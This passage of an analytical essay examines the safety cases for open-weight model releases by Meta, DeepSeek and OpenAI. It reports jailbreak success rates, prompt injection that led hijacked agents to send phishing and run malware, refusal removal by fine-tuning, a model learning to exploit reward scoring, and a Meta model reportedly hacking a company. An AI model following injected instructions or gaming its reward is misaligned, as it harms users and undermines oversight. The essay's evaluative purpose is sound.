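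As evidence, the letter cites Meta's experience running social networks, where its AI systems catch less sophisticated actors who use smaller systems. Zuckerberg gives no measurements. Social networks are also unusually easy to defend. Unlike most defenders, Meta runs the servers that attackers have to use, so it can see every account and delete any of them immediately. If it misses a fake account at first, it can still remove it later.

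Zuckerberg repeated the argument two years later in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (August 10, 2026). In its thought experiment, a person with the only superintelligent lawyer could win cases unfairly, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. In a lawsuit, though, each side can answer the other before the case is decided, while the victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic may have no chance to respond before they are harmed.

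### Phishing, software flaws and biological attack

Zuckerberg's three steps work well for phishing, which most closely resembles the social-network case. Access to models was already fairly equal in 2024, since a downloadable rival had ranked above Llama at persuasion in the tests. A large email provider has far more computing power than most scammers, and one improvement to its filter protects all its customers.

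These safeguards work less well when the provider cannot read the messages. End-to-end encryption on WhatsApp, which Meta owns, hides the text from the company's servers, so recipients largely have to spot scams themselves. In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg promises a similar mode for personal AI agents, in which even Meta cannot see a user's information. There are good reasons to want such a mode, but it would also prevent Meta from monitoring misuse as it does on a social network.

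Open release lets attackers and defenders search the same code for flaws with the same model. A large software company can pay for much more searching than a lone hacker can. But volunteers, hospitals and small firms also write or run software. Some of them have less computing power than a criminal group, and almost all have less than a hostile state. Defenders may have more computing power in total, but the defender under attack may have less than its attacker.

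After a flaw is found, somebody still has to write a patch and check that it doesn't break anything, and users have to install it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company takes 30 days to find a flaw and write the patch, and its customers take another 60 to install it. If AI cuts the company's part to one day, the total falls from 90 days to 61. More computing power won't do much to shorten the 60 days customers take. Attackers can also study the patch to learn where the flaw was, which puts anyone slow to install it in more danger.

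Zuckerberg's remedy in 2026 is for AI companies to give some defenders a head start. They would share unfinished versions of new models with the government, and commit engineers to help it secure critical infrastructure, before the public gets the finished model. He adds that defenders will sometimes have more advanced models than attackers. These proposals are sensible, but they depart from the 2024 letter, in which safety came from everyone having similar models. Zuckerberg now relies partly on defenders having better models or getting them first.

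The argument is weakest for biological attacks. Governments have more computing power than a terrorist, and AI can speed up vaccine design, but it can do less to shorten the time needed to test a vaccine, manufacture it and give it to millions of people. An attacker may need to succeed only once, and a slow defense can arrive after most of the harm is done.

Defenders' advantages in biology have little to do with computing power. An attacker needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and in the 2025 laboratory trials AI gave novices only modest and uncertain help. Zuckerberg reasons similarly in Meta's essay. He wants governments to reduce biological risk by limiting the physical production and distribution of harmful materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling the spread of knowledge, and by approving new treatments faster. Meta can't provide either of these societal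 defenses.

Zuckerberg also offers some evidence that the danger is small. People have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so on a significant scale, perhaps because it is less profitable than cyberattacks. This is a fair argument about how often people attempt such attacks, but some attackers have motives other than money, and the past record comes from a time when an attack required more expertise. Zuckerberg himself calls for humility because there are so few precedents.

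### Objections, and the case for openness

Zuckerberg writes that if harmful examples begin to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy". The developer of a closed model could respond by adding a filter the same day, but with an open model Meta could change only its next release. This is the timing problem that had worried NTIA. A plan to wait for evidence is weakest for biological attacks, because the first clear evidence could be a catastrophe.

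Platformer, a technology newsletter, objects that the essay treats AI safety as a question of who holds power and neglects whether people can control the systems at all. Its argument about large and small actors depends on models doing what their owners want. If models sometimes pursue goals of their own, giving one to every institution doesn't simply strengthen the institutions. The essay's timing was awkward in this respect, because it appeared days after one of Meta's own models had hacked another company (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

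Zuckerberg replies that a single controlling institution would be more dangerous. He thinks the worst case is a laboratory that trains powerful models and keeps them for itself, because then no other system could check it. Fight for the Future (2026), a campaign group that has worked against Meta's business model and "almost never agrees with Zuckerberg", agreed with him about this. It called open-source AI vital for defending against a future controlled by oligarchs. Even if they are right, a particular model may still be too dangerous to publish, since an open ecosystem doesn't require every model to be open.

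A more practical reply is that open models help defenders who are neither rich nor well connected. A government agency or a large bank may get early access to a closed model, but a small security team probably won't. Closed models may also refuse to examine malicious code, even for a defender, and some victims of an attack can't send confidential records to an outside company. An open model avoids these problems. In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg gives the example of Hugging Face, which runs a popular site for sharing models. The company relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities during a security incident in 2026. He describes this in one sentence and doesn't say how much the models helped or what else the company could have used. The example is still better evidence than the social-network comparison, because the defender didn't control the attacker's platform.

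Commey's model, in which scattered defenders gain more from a release than sophisticated adversaries do, gives this reply some theoretical support. The reply is strong for cybersecurity, because defenders need to find the same flaws as attackers, and an AI model that helps one group will usually help the other. It is weaker for biology. An open model may help scientists develop treatments, but a hospital facing an outbreak needs vaccines, beds and staff far more than model weights.

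### From caution in 2025 to Muse Glimmer

Zuckerberg had reserved the option to keep some models closed. On a 2024 podcast, he said that it might not be safe to open-source AI after a significant change in its capabilities (Fortune, 2025). In a July 2025 letter on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Engadget thought he was preparing for a much less open future, although he said the company would continue to release some of its work. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, already provided for holding back a model that was too risky.

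This caution is hard to reconcile with the 2024 letter. If larger institutions can check smaller actors whenever both have similar models, a stronger model shouldn't need special treatment. Zuckerberg may have come to doubt that the defense would always keep up. He may also have had commercial reasons. Fortune points out that publishing a powerful model lets rivals copy it, though Zuckerberg had said in 2024 that Meta's business did not depend on selling access to models.

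Meta initially kept its next major model, Muse Spark, on its own servers. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* concluded that the model's chemical and biological capabilities probably reached Meta's "high risk" category before safeguards. After adding several layers of protection, Meta considered the remaining risk acceptable for use within its chatbot, Meta AI. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* takes the same approach to a variant of the model. Its rating of "moderate or lower" applies to a chat interface within Meta AI with mitigations in place. Because Meta deployed the model itself, it did not have to assume that someone else would install the filters.

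Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, which it released on the same day as Zuckerberg's 2026 essay. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, describes it as a family of models designed to run on a laptop. Meta trained the 30-billion-parameter version to imitate the larger Muse Spark, a technique called distillation. In the essay, Zuckerberg announced that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them. This gives someone other than Zuckerberg the power to stop a release, but neither he nor the directors can install guardrails on other people's computers.

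### What Meta expected of deployers in 2026

Meta's model card *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* repeats the advice from 2024. Meta strongly recommends using the model "as part of an overall AI system with additional guardrails" suited to the application. It evaluated common uses with filters on prompts and answers, and advises developers to have a person confirm any irreversible action before an AI agent takes it.

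Honest deployers have good reason to follow this advice. In one test, 28.4% of attempts to hijack an agent succeeded against Muse Glimmer, compared with 25.6% against Google's Gemma 4 and 40.3% against Alibaba's Qwen3.6, two rivals of similar size.

Meta designed Muse Glimmer to run on consumer hardware without a network connection, so the person using it will often be the only deployer. The model card page shows 136,783 downloads in a month, and Meta can't know which of those copies run with a filter.

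Companies that do host the model may also pass the job on. In its *Muse Glimmer* documentation, NVIDIA tells deployers to run their own safety evaluation and add appropriate guardrails, and calls trustworthy AI "a shared responsibility". Each company's advice is reasonable by itself, but together they leave the work to whoever comes last in the chain, as Kapoor and colleagues had warned.

For severe risks, Meta relied more on a comparison with other open models than on deployers. It ran six chemistry and biology benchmarks on Muse Glimmer, its two rivals of similar size, and Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The table shows the scores on five of these benchmarks as percentages.

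| Benchmark | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.6 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogens (HPCT) | 52.3 | 54.0 | 48.7 | 59.6 |
| Virology (VCT) | 37.0 | 43.5 | 33.7 | 48.0 |
| Biology (WMDP) | 86.5 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 89.1 |
| Chemistry (WMDP) | 75.2 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 84.2 |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 80.2 | 75.8 | 69.1 | 81.9 |

Kimi K3 scored highest on all six. Meta concluded that Muse Glimmer was "unlikely to materially enable new threats upon release". Separate tests on the obstacles that usually stop real attackers also produced a rating of moderate or lower risk.

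This is a marginal-risk argument, and it would hold even if no deployer installed a filter. It is strongest for an attacker who can use Kimi K3. An attacker working offline on an ordinary computer would have to choose among the smaller models, and for them the argument is less clear-cut. Muse Glimmer beat both of its rivals on the biology questions and on laboratory protocols, the latter by more than four points. That is a small advance on what was already available.

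Meta inferred that Muse Glimmer's cyber risk was moderate or lower because the model is broadly weaker than the first Muse Spark, which had received that rating. It did not base the rating on tests of Muse Glimmer itself. A weaker model should be less capable of an attack, but risk also depends on the safeguards around a model, and Muse Spark ran on Meta's servers. If Muse Spark's cyber rating depended on protections there, it does not carry over to a model that anyone can run without them.

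When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would publish the weights, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. On October 15, Meta published the weights of a large Muse Spark model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters that can run on two desktop Macs.

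Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because its weights would be public, and announced that the model had met Meta's thresholds for release. The company put detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report. The announcement mentions no filters that hosts should add. The original Muse Spark had been acceptable with protections that Meta ran inside its own chatbot, which people who download the open version don't get. For the release to be as safe as the hosted model, Muse Spark Open would have to contain less knowledge of dangerous chemistry and biology, or its safety training would have to survive attackers' attempts to remove it. The announcement gives no results on either point.

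## DeepSeek-R1, January to September 2025: a safety report after the release

DeepSeek published the weights of R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers, and it roughly matched OpenAI's closed model o1 on mathematics and coding tests. Unlike Meta with Llama 3.1, DeepSeek released no uplift studies or free filters with R1. Its safety report came out in September, almost eight months after the weights, with a revised version of the R1 paper in the journal *Nature*.

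### What DeepSeek said about misuse in January

DeepSeek (2025) released R1 under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the model, and told readers of the release notice to "Distill & commercialize freely!" DeepSeek did not mention misuse in the notice or the model card.

The advice in the card is about getting good answers. For instance, DeepSeek told users to avoid system prompts, the standing instructions that a host places before a user's messages. Hosts often put safety rules there, so a host that followed this advice would have needed another way to enforce them. DeepSeek made R1 by further training another of its models, DeepSeek-V3-Base. That model's card also had no information on risks or intended uses, according to the OSAI Index, which rates how open AI releases are.

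The January preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, has a little more on safety. DeepSeek described a final stage of training meant to make the model more helpful and less harmful, in which it checked both R1's reasoning and its final answers for harmful content. The only effect of the safety training it reported was that R1 had started refusing some questions on a Chinese test of factual knowledge. R1 scored 63.7% on the test, and DeepSeek thought it could have scored over 70% without the safety training. The company gave no safety test results or advice to hosts, and it did not discuss what attackers could already get elsewhere. The limitations it listed were matters such as mixing languages and weak performance in software engineering.

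DeepSeek also released six smaller distilled models that day, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. It fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples prepared with R1, but skipped the reinforcement learning stage that included R1's harmlessness training. Academic evaluations later found distilled models less safe than the safety-trained models they came from. Far more people can run these models than the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

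### How peer review led to a safety report

R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek toned down its humanlike descriptions of the model and added details about the training data and safety in response to reviewers. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, welcomed the precedent, saying it is hard to judge whether a system poses risks when its developer keeps this process private.

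*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) was published on September 17, 2025, with an ethics statement that acknowledges two dangers missing from the preprint. Jailbreaks can get R1 to produce dangerous material such as plans for making explosives, and its stronger reasoning can make them more practical. Others can also fine-tune a public model in ways that damage its built-in protections.

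The paper also describes the safety training in more detail. DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe and used them to train a reward model, which scores answers during training. But R1 learned from general prompts and preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage, because DeepSeek had found that with more such steps the model could learn to exploit flaws in the scoring.

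The safety report takes up about eleven pages of the paper's supplement. It could not have informed the decision to release R1, at least in its present form, because DeepSeek took many of the benchmark scores from a public leaderboard in April 2025, and one of the rival models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out after R1. Reviewers can ask for tests and question how DeepSeek interprets them, but nobody could withdraw R1 by the time they reviewed it.

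### The risk control system

DeepSeek's chat service uses what the company calls a risk control system. After each exchange, it compares the user's message with a list of keywords common in discussions of safety and ethics. If there is a match, it sends the message and R1's answer in a review prompt to DeepSeek-V3, an earlier DeepSeek model. V3 checks the answer against 11 rules, explains its judgment and lists any rules the answer breaks. The system then decides whether to retract the exchange.

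The rules cover weapons, controlled biochemicals and hacking, but also profanity, stock tips and earthquake predictions. One requires answers to comply with local laws and policies, and another forbids teaching people to get around network restrictions. DeepSeek designed the system to enforce a general content policy, and only a small part of that policy concerns serious attacks.

The design's weak point is its keyword list, because a harmful request that contains none of the listed words never reaches V3. It saves compute, though, because V3 processes only the flagged conversations.

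Other hosts could build something similar, because DeepSeek published the review prompt in full and anyone can download V3. But DeepSeek did not publish the keyword list, and a host would need enough hardware to run a second model as large as R1, or would have to use a smaller one.

### Public safety benchmarks

DeepSeek compared R1 with other models on six public benchmarks, which cover topics such as self-harm, social bias and dangerous instructions. It took the results for four of these from HELM, an evaluation site run by researchers at Stanford, and produced the other two itself. The table shows safety scores as percentages, where higher is safer. GPT-4o is the version from May 2024, and Qwen is the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

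| Model | Average of six benchmarks | HarmBench only |
|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 85.9 | 35.0 |
| R1 with the control system | 95.0 | 89.3 |
| GPT-4o | 92.2 | 72.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94.6 | 83.3 |
| Qwen | 95.3 | 83.0 |

R1's average is close to those of its rivals with the control system and nine points lower without it. The whole drop comes from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. On the other five benchmarks, R1 averages 96.1%, the same as GPT-4o. Nearly every model scores above 90% on those five, so they do little to distinguish safer models from less safe ones.

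DeepSeek attributed the HarmBench result to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". Failures on such questions would matter little for public safety, but they explain at most 25 of the 65 points that R1 by itself lost, because copyright accounts for only 100 of the 400 requests in HarmBench's standard text set.

Part of the remaining loss comes from R1's visible reasoning, which sometimes contained harmful material even when the final answer was acceptable. When DeepSeek judged only the final answer, R1's score without the control system rose from 35% to 58%. Anyone who runs a private copy can read the reasoning, so the lower score is the relevant one for them.

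### The internal test

DeepSeek also wrote its own test. It divided safety problems into 28 subcategories, wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each, and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. The subcategories fall into four groups: discrimination, illegal behavior, harmful behavior, and moral and ethical issues.

A later version of GPT-4o labeled each answer "safe" if it was relevant and acknowledged the risks, "unsafe" if it broke ethical or safety standards, and "rejected" if the tested model or its filter simply declined. DeepSeek checked a sample by hand and found that people agreed with more than 95% of the labels.

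Without the control system, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the questions, the highest rate of any model tested. GPT-4o's rate was 22.0%, Qwen's was 13.8% and Claude's was 10.7%. The control system reduced R1's rate to 8.5% but raised the share of rejected questions from 5.6% to 27.3%. Claude was nearly as safe as R1 with the control system, and it rejected only 3.6% of the questions.

DeepSeek's statement that R1 performs "exceptionally well" on questions about illegal behavior applies to its own service, which includes the control system, and not to the model it published. With the control system, R1 gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of those questions. Without it, the rate was 28.9%, again the worst in the comparison, and 32.5% on questions about harmful behavior.

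The company then translated the test into 50 languages, for a total of 9,330 questions. It gave five points for a safe answer, four for a rejection and none for an unsafe answer. R1 alone earned 74.2% of the possible points, about the same as GPT-4o. With the control system, it earned 85.9%, close to Claude's 88.3%. R1 alone scored at least 60% in every language, while GPT-4o scored below 60% in two.

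### Jailbreaks

For its last test, DeepSeek collected 2,232 jailbreak templates and combined them at random with questions from the internal test. The table shows the percentage of answers that were unsafe with and without a jailbreak, and the percentage of jailbreak attempts that the model or its filter rejected.

| Model | Unsafe, plain question | Unsafe, with jailbreak | Rejected, with jailbreak |
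|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| R1 with the control system | 8.5 | 4.3 | 87.3 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
| Qwen | 13.8 | 29.7 | 25.2 |

R1 alone gave unsafe answers to jailbreaks in 85.9% of cases. The control system stopped about 95% of these answers, but only about two-thirds of the unsafe answers to plain questions. This may be because a jailbreak template adds a lot of text to a question, which gives the software more chances to find a word on its keyword list, and because V3's first rule is to look for manipulation.

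DeepSeek attributed the high rate to the lack of a risk control system around local copies, which it said makes jailbreaks a more severe problem for open models. The results for Qwen, which is also open-weight, don't fit this well. Qwen gave unsafe answers to 29.7% of jailbreaks, a slightly lower rate than the closed GPT-4o. DeepSeek's figures for other companies' models include any external risk controls, which could have lowered Qwen's rate. But V3, which has the same base model as R1 and was also tested without a filter, had a rate of only 36.4%. Much of R1's weakness must therefore come from how DeepSeek trained it, and another developer could publish weights without the same problem.

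These results are also hard to reconcile with the main paper, in which Guo and colleagues rated R1's inherent safety as "moderate" and comparable with GPT-4o's. That rating is roughly accurate for plain questions, although in the supplement DeepSeek called both GPT-4o and R1 on its own "relatively unsafe". It is inaccurate for jailbreaks, where R1's rate of unsafe answers was almost three times GPT-4o's. The comparison is somewhat unfair to R1, because the scores for closed models include any filters their developers run. But attackers who download R1 don't have to get past such filters, as they would with a closed model.

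The 4.3% figure for the filtered service probably understates how often a real attacker would succeed. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, an AI governance researcher's account of a critical review of the *Nature* paper, calls the safety evaluation thorough but objects that all the tests were static. DeepSeek used a fixed set of templates, while a real attacker can change a prompt after seeing it fail. As with Llama Guard, repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. If 20 templates each had an independent 4.3% chance of working, at least one would work 58% of the time.

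### DeepSeek's advice to deployers

DeepSeek recommended that developers who offer R1 as a service "implement a similar risk control system". This is sound advice, since DeepSeek's own tests show how much difference such a system makes. Like Meta, DeepSeek relied on deployers to supply a safeguard that it could not build into the weights. But Meta published its filters on the day it released Llama 3.1, while DeepSeek gave this advice eight months after releasing R1. A company that started hosting R1 in January would have found nothing about filters in the model card or the preprint.

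DeepSeek offered no evidence that deployers follow the advice. It did not survey hosts or test R1 on anyone else's service, and the MIT license does not require a host to install a filter. DeepSeek also did not discuss who is responsible if the model produces harmful content, which *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* treats as the most important omission.

At least one large company did make its own version safer. TechRepublic's *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Rules* describes DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei developed with Zhejiang University by retraining R1 instead of adding a filter. The new model blocked nearly all of 14 common types of harmful request and scored within 1% of the original on several tests of ability, but it resisted jailbreaks only a little more than 40% of the time.

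Huawei aimed to meet the Chinese government's standards, which cover politically sensitive content as well as toxic speech and incitement to crime. This suggests that regulation can motivate deployers more than a recommendation does, but that they will build safeguards against whatever the regulator cares about. The original R1 is still available to anyone who prefers it.

### What the safety report left out

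Nearly every number in the safety report is a rate of safe, unsafe or rejected answers. These rates measure how often R1 responds to a harmful request, but not whether the response would help anyone carry out an attack or whether the person could have found the same information on the web. An unsafe answer about family ethics counts as much as one about a bomb. None of the 28 subcategories is specifically about chemical or biological weapons.

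DeepSeek reported no uplift study and no tests of dangerous capabilities in biology, chemistry or hacking. It may have done more than it published. According to tech360.tv, the company had previously evaluated "frontier risks", a term for the most serious dangers from advanced AI, but the safety report includes no such results.

The report also contains no test of R1 after hostile fine-tuning, although Guo and colleagues name this as a danger. The scores for R1 alone therefore describe only the model as DeepSeek published it, and an attacker can make it less safe.

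DeepSeek could have argued that R1 added little marginal risk. In the preprint, R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 75.7% for OpenAI's o1 and 54.5% for QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba. R1 scored well above the open model, but under NTIA's definition a risk is marginal only if it also exceeds the risk from closed models, so o1's slightly higher score would support the argument.

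However, an attacker also needs a model that answers harmful requests. In DeepSeek's jailbreak test, o1 gave unsafe answers 12.1% of the time and R1 alone did so 85.9% of the time. R1 may therefore have given attackers reliable access to a level of ability that o1's safeguards mostly blocked. Neither GPQA nor a jailbreak test can establish whether that ability was enough to make a serious attack easier. The laboratory trials of 2025 suggest that even strong models gave novices only modest practical help in biology.

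### Outside tests of refusals

Outside researchers tested R1's refusals long before DeepSeek published its own results. Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, reported the best-known result less than two weeks after the release. Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had used an automated method to turn 50 random HarmBench requests into jailbreaks, and R1 complied with all 50.

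Cisco's jailbreak succeeded in all 50 attempts, but with a sample of that size, the true success rate could be as low as 93%. Cisco also sells AI security products, so it had a commercial reason to publicize an alarming number. But DeepSeek's later figure of 85.9%, from a larger set of templates and different questions, broadly supports the finding.

In the same test, Llama 3.1 405B complied with 96% of the requests, GPT-4o with 86%, and o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1, with 26%. R1 was far easier to jailbreak than o1-preview but hardly easier than Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta had released six months earlier. R1 added better reasoning, but it offered little new to an attacker who only wanted a model that wouldn't refuse.

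Fine-tuning is the other way to remove refusals. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) tested it on the 70-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 and on closed models whose developers sold fine-tuning services. The paper described R1's guardrails as "illusory and easily removed", but said the same of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku. This weakens the case for treating R1 as uniquely dangerous, since attackers could already remove refusals from closed models until the developers tightened or closed those services.

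### The CAISI evaluation

On September 30, 2025, less than two weeks after the *Nature* paper, the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its own tests comparing several DeepSeek models with American ones. Its main security results were for R1-0528, a May 2025 update of R1.

When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. In CAISI's prompt injection tests, AI agents using R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents using leading American models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

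The evaluation warrants caution because the White House had instructed CAISI to examine Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as evidence that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Neither result shows that DeepSeek intended any harm. But the jailbreak result is hard to dismiss as politically motivated, because DeepSeek had just published a similar one.

The hijacking test matters to honest deployers, who can reduce the danger with filters or by choosing another model. The jailbreak figure is most useful to a host deciding how much filtering R1 needs. It is less informative about determined attackers, because they can also remove an American open-weight model's refusals by fine-tuning.

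CAISI also measured ability at hacking tasks, which DeepSeek's safety report had not covered. The gap was largest on software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more than the best DeepSeek model. This comparison is closer to a test of marginal risk than any refusal rate is, and it suggests that DeepSeek's models had no hacking abilities that closed models lacked. But the developers of closed models could watch for misuse and cut off the people responsible.

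## gpt-oss, August 2025: tests against other open models

OpenAI published the weights of two text-only reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on August 5, 2025. The larger has about 117 billion parameters and fits on one data-center chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller can run in 16 gigabytes. The company described its safety tests the same day in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of the misuse tests, in which five OpenAI researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could before its release.

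### Two questions about the larger model

OpenAI asked two questions about gpt-oss-120b:

1. Could an attacker's further training bring it to High capability in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity?
2. Would its release significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models?

OpenAI answered no to both questions. The first was whether the model reached a fixed level, High, in the company's Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it could give a novice meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. The second was about marginal risk compared with other open-weight models. It matters because a model below High could still be the most dangerous one available for download. Wallace and colleagues treated this kind of comparison as more important than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do so little after publishing a model's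 weights.

Neither document defines how large an advance must be to count as "significant". This would have mattered less if gpt-oss had been plainly behind its rivals, but it was ahead of them on some tests.

OpenAI's framework also tracks AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. The researchers left this category out of their attack tests because gpt-oss was far from the High level in it, and they didn't think a little more training would change that.

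### Acting as the attacker

Wallace and colleagues begin by criticizing how developers of earlier open-weight models estimated possible harm. The developers measured how often a model refused unsafe requests, but an attacker can alter the model before using it. The researchers cite the papers on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples.

This criticism is unfair to Meta, which had run two uplift studies on Llama 3.1 and used a version without refusals in its phishing test. But neither Meta nor DeepSeek reported training its model to be better at attacks, so a narrower criticism holds. Zvi Mowshowitz made the same complaint in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, writing that the two companies don't visibly stop to ask what malicious fine-tuning could do.

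For its malicious fine-tuning, OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing requests. The researchers then made one version for biology and another for hacking, giving each more training in its subject and practice with tools such as a web browser. They used the same training system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. The company kept the altered models private, and the paper only outlines the method to avoid instructing attackers.

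OpenAI assumed an attacker who is skilled in machine learning, can collect specialist data, and can spend at least a million dollars on computing, but can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The final training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. That is also within a seven-figure budget, so the assumption that the attacker can't build a comparable model depends at least as much on expertise as on money, although this estimate excludes staff and failed experiments.

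OpenAI easily reduced the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts to almost zero without lowering its performance on general science questions. The altered model beat the expert baseline on one of the biology tests, which asks directly about creating a biological threat. The original model had scored zero on that test because it refused to answer, a result that would have seemed very reassuring to a developer who measured only refusals.

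OpenAI had also tried to limit what gpt-oss knew by filtering hazardous material out of its training data and roughly halving the data from several biology sources. To see whether the halving had helped, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. With refusals removed from both, the two models did about equally well in biology. The researchers took this as a sign that attackers might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology data, but they did not test that. They also acknowledged that restoring the filtered documents might make the model more capable.

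The case for releasing gpt-oss therefore depends on the model being too weak to cause much additional harm, even after an attacker has trained it further. The case can't rest on the model's refusals, and the reduction in biology data did not measurably weaken the model.

### Biology scores, experts and o3

The researchers used four biology tests of their own:

- **Tacit knowledge** consists of multiple-choice questions whose answers are hard to find without knowing people in the field or having tried the procedure.
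- **Threat questions** ask for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat.
- **ProtocolQA** describes a published laboratory procedure with a serious error in it and the result of following it, and asks how to fix the procedure. The version OpenAI used has 108 questions with short written answers.
- **TroubleshootingBench** does much the same with 52 procedures that scientists had used themselves and that aren't available online. It was new, so no model could have seen the answers during training.

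The table shows scores from the main chart in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* as percentages. The values come from Papernotes' online summary of the paper. "Tuned gpt-oss" is the version OpenAI trained to be as capable as possible in biology.

| Model | Tacit knowledge | Threat questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert baseline | 80 | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |
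| o3 | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Tuned gpt-oss | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| gpt-oss before tuning | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |

The tuned model scored far above experts on the threat questions, which test knowledge, but only about half as high as they did on ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to find what went wrong in an experiment. OpenAI had added training data aimed at this weakness, but the score rose by less than two points. Taking the model's most common answer over repeated attempts didn't help on the tests where the researchers tried it.

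Some of the expert baselines are harder to beat than others. The 80% baseline for tacit knowledge is the score from taking a group of experts' most popular answer to each question. The 80th-percentile score among individual experts was 63%, which every model in the table beat. On TroubleshootingBench, the 36.4% baseline is the 80th-percentile score among 12 scientists with PhDs.

OpenAI's closed model o3 is the most important comparison for the first question, because the company had already judged it to be below High. The researchers gave o3 a browser and removed its refusals. The tuned gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on tacit knowledge according to the paper's text, but about one point below according to its chart. The two models were close on that test and on the threat questions, and o3 was clearly better on the two tests about failed experiments.

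These scores come from a near-final version of gpt-oss, while the model card covers the released version, so the figures are not interchangeable. The pattern in the card is similar. On ProtocolQA, every model scored below the median expert's 42%. On the tacit knowledge test, every model scored above 63% but none scored above 80%. No model reached 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench. On the card's virology test, every model beat the human average of 40%. On all four tests, o3 scored highest.

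If o3 is below High, a model that does worse than o3 should be too. But according to METR (2025), a research organization that reviewed OpenAI's method, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. METR also notes that OpenAI has not published its thresholds. In July 2025, OpenAI had begun to treat a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The tuned gpt-oss may therefore have been only moderately below the level that would have worried OpenAI.

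OpenAI defines High capability in biology by whether a model helps novices, but it did not test gpt-oss for this. It relied on test questions, most of them harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. Later evidence suggests that these questions overstated the danger. In the largest laboratory trial, novices got only modest and uncertain help from o3 and similar models. gpt-oss is worse than o3 at diagnosing failed experiments, so it would probably have helped them no more than o3 did.

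### The unequal comparison with open rivals

The researchers compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. They concluded that the release might add "a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities" without significantly advancing what open models could do.

The tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly better than R1-0528 on ProtocolQA. The differences on the threat questions could have been due to chance. On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss outscored all three rival models by a statistically significant margin, both before and after tuning.

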